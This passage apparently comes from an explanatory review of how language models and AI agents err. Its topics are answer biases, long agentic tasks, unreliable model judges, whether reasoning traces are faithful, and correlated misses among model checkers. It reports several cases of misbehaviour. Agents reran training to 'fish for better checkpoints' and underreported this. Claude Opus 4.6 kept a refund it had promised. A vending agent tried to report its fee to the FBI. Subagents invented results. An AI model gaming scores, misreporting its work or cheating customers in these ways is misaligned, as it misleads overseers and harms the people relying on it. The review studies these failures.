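A model that always answers "no" never endorses the action when asked if it approves and always endorses it when asked if it opposes, so its score is 0 − 1 = −1. A model that always answers "yes" scores 1, and a consistent model scores 0.

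Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without extended thinking, close to the most extreme score possible. Part of this came from the order of the options, because the prompt ended with "yes or no" and the model also tended to choose whichever option came last. Huang estimated that the word "no" contributed −0.70 and its position −0.21, which implies a score of about −0.49 if the prompt had said "no or yes". The exact values are uncertain because fewer than half of the planned sets of answers were complete and readable.

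With extended thinking, Sonnet 4.5's score moved about 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved by about 0.3 each. But reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini less consistent. Its score rose from 0.01 with no reasoning to 0.19 at low effort, a bias towards "yes", and was still 0.11 at high effort.

A score near zero can also hide a bias. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 without reasoning. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced their order and meaning, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. This bias measured 0.42 on the same scale. When Huang reversed the whole question, as the original study had, instead of swapping one verb, the bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

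The bias towards "no" is therefore no longer typical of leading models, although some still had it in 2026. Huang also avoided forcing a yes or no by having models describe their decision in their own words and a separate model record which course they had chosen. The tested models committed to one course in 97.5% of answers, and these choices agreed well with their numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87).

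### Newer models and omission bias

Huang did not measure omission bias. Lee and colleagues did, using 218 pairs like the one about the deer. These are the results for eight of their 13 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning:

| | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
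| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that was only careless would show omission bias and action bias about equally often. Almost all the inconsistencies of the first five models in the table favored inaction, so their errors were systematic. The last three models' inconsistencies favored action more often than inaction, either slightly or by a wide margin. One of these three, GPT-4o, was also tested in Cheung and colleagues' study, so a model's result can depend on the dilemmas.

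Because "no" always means doing nothing in these questions, a model that simply prefers the word "no" would appear to have omission bias. This is a particular concern for Claude Sonnet 4.5, given its score on Huang's test. Lee and colleagues also selected the pairs by having a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and keeping the pairs on which the philosophers disagreed. For the eight models in the main experiment, the average rate of omission bias was 30% on the selected pairs but about 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs. No people answered the questions, so the results can't show whether newer models still have more omission bias than people.

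Asking those eight models to think step by step reduced their average omission bias from 30% to 14%. Only half of that reduction was an improvement, because the shares of consistent answers and of action bias each rose by about eight points. For example, Gemma-3-12B's omission bias fell from 55.0% to 9.6%, while its action bias rose from 0.9% to 23.4%.

Asking models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised average omission bias to 40%. Asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised it to 57%, even though a consistent adviser would need to make that comparison. Lee and colleagues suspect that both instructions fail because the model produces an answer first and then justifies it. Asking them to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average to 21%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 49% to 90%.

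### Whether omission bias is a mistake

Many people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, even if the outcome is the same. On that view, a model that prefers inaction may be giving defensible advice. A driver could, without contradiction, answer "no" both to ordering the deer's death and to stopping a friend who has decided to end its suffering. Lee and colleagues call this pair of answers biased because the outcomes differ, but people who distinguish between acting and allowing deny that only outcomes matter. Lee and colleagues themselves say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

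This defence does not cover every case. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling it for a patient with the same condition and risks. The distinction between killing and letting die does little to justify this difference. It also doesn't explain why the models were almost always altruistic when altruism required no action, since those problems were about helping and people made no such distinction.

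Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" is harder to defend. The situation and the default are the same in both questions, and the person must either leave or stay, so no view about the moral importance of action makes the two answers compatible. Someone who thinks leaving is wrong should stay, and someone who thinks both choices are acceptable can still pick one.

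Whether the answers are inconsistent depends on the exact question. Answering "no" to both "Would I be in the wrong if I left?" and "Would I be in the wrong if I stayed?" can be consistent, because either choice may be acceptable. 404 Media describes some of the Reddit questions in roughly this form, so part of the measured bias could be a reasonable judgement that nobody is to blame. People's much smaller bias of 4.6 points suggests that this doesn't explain all of the models' bias. Huang's questions have a similar weakness, since someone who is neutral neither approves nor opposes. Questions about which of two mutually exclusive actions to take avoid the problem.

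## Long professional tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system and a program that runs code. It can take actions itself, whereas the models in the moral dilemmas only gave advice for a person to act on. The model writes a command, ordinary software called a scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of time or money. The scaffold also stores the agent's notes and repeats its instructions.

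Tasks that take hours or days expose errors that don't show up in single questions, where the solver already knows what to look into. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells training data to AI developers, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and is deciding whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that she could exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax on either date. It didn't mention that she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she will lose the exclusion if the sale slips past August 2027. The agent answered the question without checking what could go wrong, much as models in the blood cancer cases chose treatments without requesting the genetic results.

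Long tasks also require an agent to give up a plan that isn't working and to judge when the work is good enough to hand over, skills that short questions rarely test.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors on different steps are independent, the probability of completing the task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

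At 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability of success rises to about 0.90. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

Real agents can also repair their errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine errors in ten leaves an error in 0.1% of steps, so it too completes about 90% of its tasks. Errors may also cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of that task wrong, but otherwise makes no errors. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%.

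An error can do more damage when later steps depend on it. If an agent copies a wrong figure from a document, every calculation that uses the figure will be wrong, and comparing the results won't reveal the mistake. The later the agent notices, the more work it has to redo. The error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of success on a long task unless one also knows which errors the agent can detect.

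### Six days on an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data received by models that make predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

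The agents were good at repairing technical faults. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every obstacle except a bug in the scaffold. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents could also delegate work to subagents, which are other copies of the model. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

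The agents were much worse at repairing a bad plan. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on one after five hours. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals could not solve the problem. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail.

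A subagent reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Some models tested on SaliTrap likewise identified a problem but did not act on it.

The agents also managed their budgets badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, the agent instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a proper test of the one it chose.

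The study is open to several objections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had found nothing. The scaffold bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working text. Despite this difference, the two papers had similar faults. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the study team's summary in AI as Normal Technology, objected that the results measure the model and the scaffold together. The rerun changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects, but it does make it less likely that the faults were specific to one combination.

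The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the original researchers had worked on their questions for months and nobody gave a researcher six days and the same budget. A person might also have submitted a weak negative result under those conditions. But the reviewers mostly objected to the choice of data and the conclusions, and the agents had time and money left to improve both.

### Overstated results and deliberate cheating

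Agents overstated their results in a research test with a measurable goal. The research group Epoch AI asked them to invent a way to train language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The goal was to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

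Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both agents also described useless mechanisms in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

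The agents recognised in their transcripts that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). That looks more like cheating than the reasoning error of mistaking a lucky score for progress, although Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour and found none. Their agents started with striking claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies and honestly reported a negative result in this one, so the tasks may explain the difference. Epoch's agents had to raise a score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers.

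A third possibility is that agents withhold effort. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the version that Epoch tested had the same limits, its score partly reflects Anthropic's policy. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents that stop early with money left are misjudging what they can do in an hour, rather than holding back. The misjudgment would come from learning from text by people, who work far more slowly.

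The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but this helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method without acknowledging it and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, then abandoned it after several failed experiments. It seems to have given too much weight to its early results, like the agents that rejected their best ideas on little evidence.

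This test sets a very high standard. SDPO became the target because it had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A fairer human baseline would come from giving several researchers the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours of computing, then counting how many found anything comparable to SDPO.

### Office work and freelance projects

Most professional work has no single score to improve, and much of it is less ambitious than research. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his own work. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover and explained results without evidence. After about forty comments from Ho, it fixed some faults,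 such as missing graphs, but introduced new ones. The agents did worst at copying an article to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text to one site and then invented the footnotes.

By October, Epoch had expanded this into 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and given them to six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the models' work against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

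An agent that scores 65% may be able to take over less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a single serious fault can make a report unusable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing suggests that it did this deliberately. It overlooked that its own limit had caused the failures, and every later step depended on this mistake.

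*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports new results, again graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the contractor standard when they analysed a data centre.

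Models showed similar faults on research tasks to those on the longer projects. They recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which may help explain why they revised so little.

These scores understate how much of Epoch's work models can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The standard is also demanding enough that a person's first draft might not score 100%, since Ho's own articles usually get many comments from colleagues before publication.

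The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with professionals on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a professional delivered for the same project. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Scale AI analysed the rejected submissions from that time and found that 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that broke off early. Some of these failures may have come from tools or file handling rather than reasoning.

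Success rates have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, with better scaffolds than before. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the remaining 58.7% is acceptable work by human standards, because a second freelancer would not always match the first.

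### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tests whether agents can keep a simple business going for a long time. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500, paying a $2 daily fee, ordering stock by email and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who spent five hours on the task. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. One person is also a very weak baseline, because it doesn't show how much people's results vary.

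A small error can lead to much larger ones. In one logged run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come. When it could not find the stock, it decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. It then treated the continuing $2 fee as a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Checking whether the delivery had arrived would have prevented this. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

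Later models did much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, a revised version lasting a simulated year. It also reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it. Keeping the money left the model with a higher balance, so this was misconduct rather than a reasoning error.

### Consistent and varying errors

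Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make a good profit in one run and lose money in another. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measure how much of a model's error varies in this way and how much stays the same. For a numerical answer, the division is

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Incoherence, as Hägele and colleagues define it, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

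incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose three agents each estimate the cost of a repair twice, and the right answer is $100:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 and $120 | $120 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| $80 and $120 | $100 | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| $100 and $140 | $120 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

Bias corresponds to systematic error, and variance to random error. If the correct answer is $100, averaging many runs would correct an agent that answers $80 and $120 equally often, but not one that always answers $120.

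Hägele and colleagues applied this division to models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and other problems. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the trend doesn't seem to arise only because harder problems take longer. Deliberately giving a model more room to reason made it slightly more consistent. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but results on hard tasks were mixed.

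The paper suggests that as models take on harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that this goes well beyond the evidence, since larger models were more consistent in most of the experiments. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can also rise even as a model improves on both bias and variance. If bias² falls from 400 to 50 and variance from 400 to 150, the total error drops from 800 to 200, but incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

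Whether the errors look consistent also depends on which outcome one measures. All the research agents produced weak papers, which suggests a consistent error, but their budgeting errors differed, since two spent too little and one spent too quickly. Properly separating consistent errors from those that vary between runs would mean repeating the same project many times. Twenty runs on a single research question, with the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, would cost up to $60,000 in model fees.

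## Why explanations of a model's failure can be unreliable

Repeating a task many times would show whether an agent's errors are consistent, but not what causes them. To find causes, researchers often draw up a list of error types, called a failure taxonomy, and have a language model assign each wrong answer to one of them, as Braitsch and colleagues did with clinical reasoning traces. They can then report which type is most common and compare models. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried this on mathematics word problems and found what looked like the main reason models fail, but withdrew the result after checking it.

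### One wrong answer, two labels

Beesetty wanted to measure "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a required part of a problem and later drops or misapplies it. Suppose a model is asked how long a tap takes to fill a 200-litre tank if it runs at 10 litres a minute for the first 8 minutes and 6 litres a minute after that. The first 8 minutes supply 80 litres and the other 120 litres take 20 minutes, so the answer is 28 minutes. The model might mention the slower flow and work out that 120 litres remain, but then divide by 10 instead of 6, get 12 more minutes, and answer 20 minutes.

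This failure is Compositional Collapse, because the model identified the slower flow but then did not use it. It also fits Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right and a later mistake makes the rest wrong. A model that never identified the change would divide 200 by 10 and also answer 20 minutes, but its failure would be classed as Mismodeling, the category for failures that fit no other. The remaining category, Format Instability, covers answers that break a required layout.

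Twelve models attempted 22 school-level problems, each in nine of eleven languages. The problems had only eight distinct structures, with the numbers varied. After Beesetty removed 60 records with technical faults, 2,316 answers remained, of which 1,546 were wrong. For every answer, Claude Sonnet 5 received the question, the correct result and the model's full response. It judged whether the final answer was right and looked for each kind of failure except Mismodeling, either quoting evidence or writing "none". Software then checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and assigned the first one that had evidence.

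With this procedure, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, almost always Collapse and Drift, so the order of checking decided their label. When Beesetty checked for Drift first, it became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. These are the results for four of them:

| | Most common label, Collapse checked first | Most common label, Drift checked first | Failures that fit more than one category |
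|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |
| Neural-Chat-7B | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |

Mismodeling always comes last, so the other three categories can be ordered in six ways. Collapse's share of all failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order, although the answers and quoted evidence stayed the same. Collapse was the most common label in three of the orders, and Drift was the most common in the other three.

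Very weak models exaggerate the problem. Four of the twelve models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and produced almost half of the failures. Among the other eight, 38.7% of failures fitted more than one category, which is still enough to change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose most common label stayed the same when the order changed, but it was inspecting its own answers. Its mistakes may be easier to classify, or it may have judged them more favourably.

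### Agreement on the answer but not the reason

Beesetty then had native speakers of all eleven languages review 179 of the answers. They judged whether each final answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. On whether the answer was right, they and the inspector agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. On the 142 answers that the reviewers judged wrong, their labels for Collapse compared like this:

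| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Inspector: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%, barely more than the 45.7% expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.093.

Either the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the inspector was applying it differently from people. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The second reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two sets of reviewers agreed at a kappa of 0.659, while neither set's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, but the inspector applied it differently.

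Claude Sonnet 5's low agreement with the second reviewers was mostly due to its instructions. When Beesetty gave it the instructions that the human reviewers had received, agreement rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that both labelled clearly. Agreement between the model's new and earlier labels was only 0.197.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original ones counted details the model had invented as well as ones it had noticed, asked for evidence of every kind of failure, told the inspector to judge against the reference answer, and gave no example. Beesetty changed all four at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The human reviewers also all saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category. Their agreement shows that people can apply this definition consistently, but not that it identifies what went wrong inside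 the model.

### Faulty questions that look like faulty reasoning

The inspector found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Most of the excess came from two versions of a problem about what percentage of puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", so 801 of the 900 puppies, or 89%, are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". Anyone working from those translations would count only 99 spotted puppies and answer 11%, as the Bengali responses did.

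All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 reviewed answers Collapse, while the two sets of human reviewers gave that label to 4 and 8. One reviewer noted that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned". When this round of problems is excluded, the inspector used the label only 1.17 times as often as people, but agreement on individual answers was still poor (kappa 0.180).

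Beesetty also compared the numbers across translations. This revealed a Chinese problem in which eight vacant apartments per building had become entirely vacant buildings, but it could not detect the puppies' missing spots because all the numbers about the puppies were intact.

Defects like these can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, so correct responses to them are marked wrong. The defects account for 9% of the apparent errors of a weak model that makes 300 real mistakes, but 75% for a strong model that makes only 10.

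For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the questions or reference answers, 95 were in the grading and 19 were the model's. One grading program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

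The audit probably overstates how common defects are among all wrong answers. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and those questions are more likely to have wrong reference answers. The corrected score also covers fewer questions, because the physicists removed flawed ones. Some of the remaining errors were clearly real. In all four attempts at one problem, the model correctly found the three numbers it had to add, but then added their reciprocals instead.

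Careful checking can remove most such defects. *Humanity's First Exam* had already discarded many faulty prompts, and when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

### Four checks, and what agreement between models is worth

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares how often different models fail in a particular way:

1. Change the order in which the software checks the categories, and see whether the most common one changes.
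2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes difficult cases. Beesetty's early results from six languages showed almost no difference in how often the inspector and the reviewers found Collapse, because the first reviews to arrive covered the languages in which models did best.
4. If a model judge uses a label much more often than people do, read the items behind the difference before calling it a bias.

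The first two take almost no effort. The third works best with two people per item, because the first round of reviews alone would have made the category itself seem unusable.

Model judges can agree well on the causes of failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon assigned causes to 1,492 failures with a kappa of 0.81. The main categories, such as miscounting objects, are more concrete than Compositional Collapse, and a judge can often check them against the picture and the correct answer. The judges agreed less on looser descriptions, with Fable 5.2 calling 40% of the wrong answers near misses and Carbon 32%.

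The researchers spot-checked these labels but did not have people label the failures independently. A high kappa between two models doesn't show that their labels are right, because both models may follow the same misleading instructions or have learned the same habits from similar text. For instance, another grader given the same information as Li and colleagues' grader might well have rejected the same correct answers. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the inspector's original instructions, and its agreement was 0.333 with the inspector but at most 0.090 with the human reviewers.

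Sometimes people don't provide a firm standard either, because they disagree with each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had raters label the outcomes of research questions in astronomy. Kappa was 0.17 between two human raters and ranged from 0.20 to 0.71 between pairs of models. The models applied the labels more consistently, but there was no human consensus to compare their labels with.

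Model judges can be unreliable even when people agree with each other. Two people who used the taxonomy in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.906, but two model judges agreed on only 71.3% of a larger sample, and on none of the cases in one category. High overall agreement can also hide a weakness in one category. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), a model judge matched people's explanations for 85% of 200 wrong answers, compared with the 77% it would have matched by always blaming a failure to find the information. It recognised only 23 of the 39 cases where an agent had found the right information but failed to use it.

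### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a label that everyone accepts describes only what the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. In the tank problem, a model might arrive at 20 minutes immediately and then write steps that lead there. Those steps would mention the slower flow and then drop it, although the slower flow had never affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B the final answer can be detected. At successive points in each reasoning trace, they tried to predict the answer in three ways. They trained a probe on the model's internal activations, they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, and they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report whether it indicated an answer.

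On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods predicted the answer long before the reader could. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout. In one of these traces, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

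On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, so its written reasoning seems to have mattered more there. A smaller gap remained for GPT-OSS-120B. On the easier test, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often per step in traces where the probe was less confident, which suggests that its expressions of doubt were often genuine.

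The experiment by Boppana and colleagues shows that a trace can look like an open search when the outcome is already predictable. They call such traces "performative", which goes a little too far, because a person with a strong hunch may also check every option before answering. The researchers also told the reader to withhold a prediction until the text supported one, which made some delay inevitable.

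Another way to test the written steps is to corrupt one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The altered step led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school word problems like Beesetty's, and 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The steps therefore seem to affect the answer more when the task is difficult for the model.

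Jia and Mu also had a model judge whether each successful continuation had openly corrected the error or silently ignored it. Across all tasks, the share labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions, so this distinction is as unreliable as Beesetty's categories. The share of wrong answers does not depend on the judge's instructions in this way.

A model's final answer often does depend on its written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required following a chain of invented facts. They replaced the model's internal numbers at one written step with numbers from a run where that step had a different result. The final answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains. The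 steps therefore mattered less on longer problems in that model, but Jia and Mu found that they mattered more on harder tasks, so no simple rule about difficulty fits both results.

A trace can also leave out what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards and wrote down 0.8 as an intermediate value because it would lead to 4. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with hints towards wrong answers. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their traces.

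Those percentages depend on a model judge too. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young labelled the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The overall share of traces that acknowledged the hint was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% when a panel of models also reviewed the cases the search had missed, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. The methods differ mainly in whether a trace only has to mention the hint or must treat it as a reason for the answer.

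*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had a close to 90% chance of acknowledging it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference with two less personal kinds of hint. This is a reasonable point about what "unfaithful" means, but someone who reads one incomplete trace still doesn't learn what changed the answer.

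Changing the problem tests an explanation more directly, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. If a model ignores the slower flow into the tank, reducing that flow from 6 litres a minute to 4 should leave its usual answer at 20 minutes. If the answer rises instead, the slower flow must have affected it, even if the trace suggests otherwise. The test can't separate Collapse from Mismodeling, because it doesn't show whether the model identified the slower flow before ignoring it.

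## When the checker makes the same mistake

Even if nobody can explain how a model arrived at a wrong answer, the answer does less harm if a person or another model catches it in time. Language models now grade tests, filter training data and monitor other models in use. But checkers catch a mistake only if they don't make the same one, as when a doctor and a model diagnose the same patients.

Suppose two checkers inspect the same work and each misses 20% of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Now suppose their misses have a correlation r of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. With a miss rate of p, the share of faults that both miss is

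p² + r × p(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12

Three times as many faults get through. (When both checkers have the same miss rate, r equals Cohen's kappa.) A lower miss rate changes the result as follows:

| Each checker misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Both miss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of faults | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 10% of faults | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

Halving the miss rate reduces joint misses from 12% to 5.5%, while halving the correlation to 0.25 reduces them only to 8%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce joint misses more than a more independent one.

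### How alike models' errors are

When researchers calculate Cohen's kappa only from whether each answer is right or wrong, it doesn't show whether two wrong answers are the same. This matters because someone who compares two different wrong answers will at least notice the conflict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that accounts for this, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Like kappa, CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but it defines agreement differently.

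Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each samples its answer from its own probabilities over the options. Expected agreement is that probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

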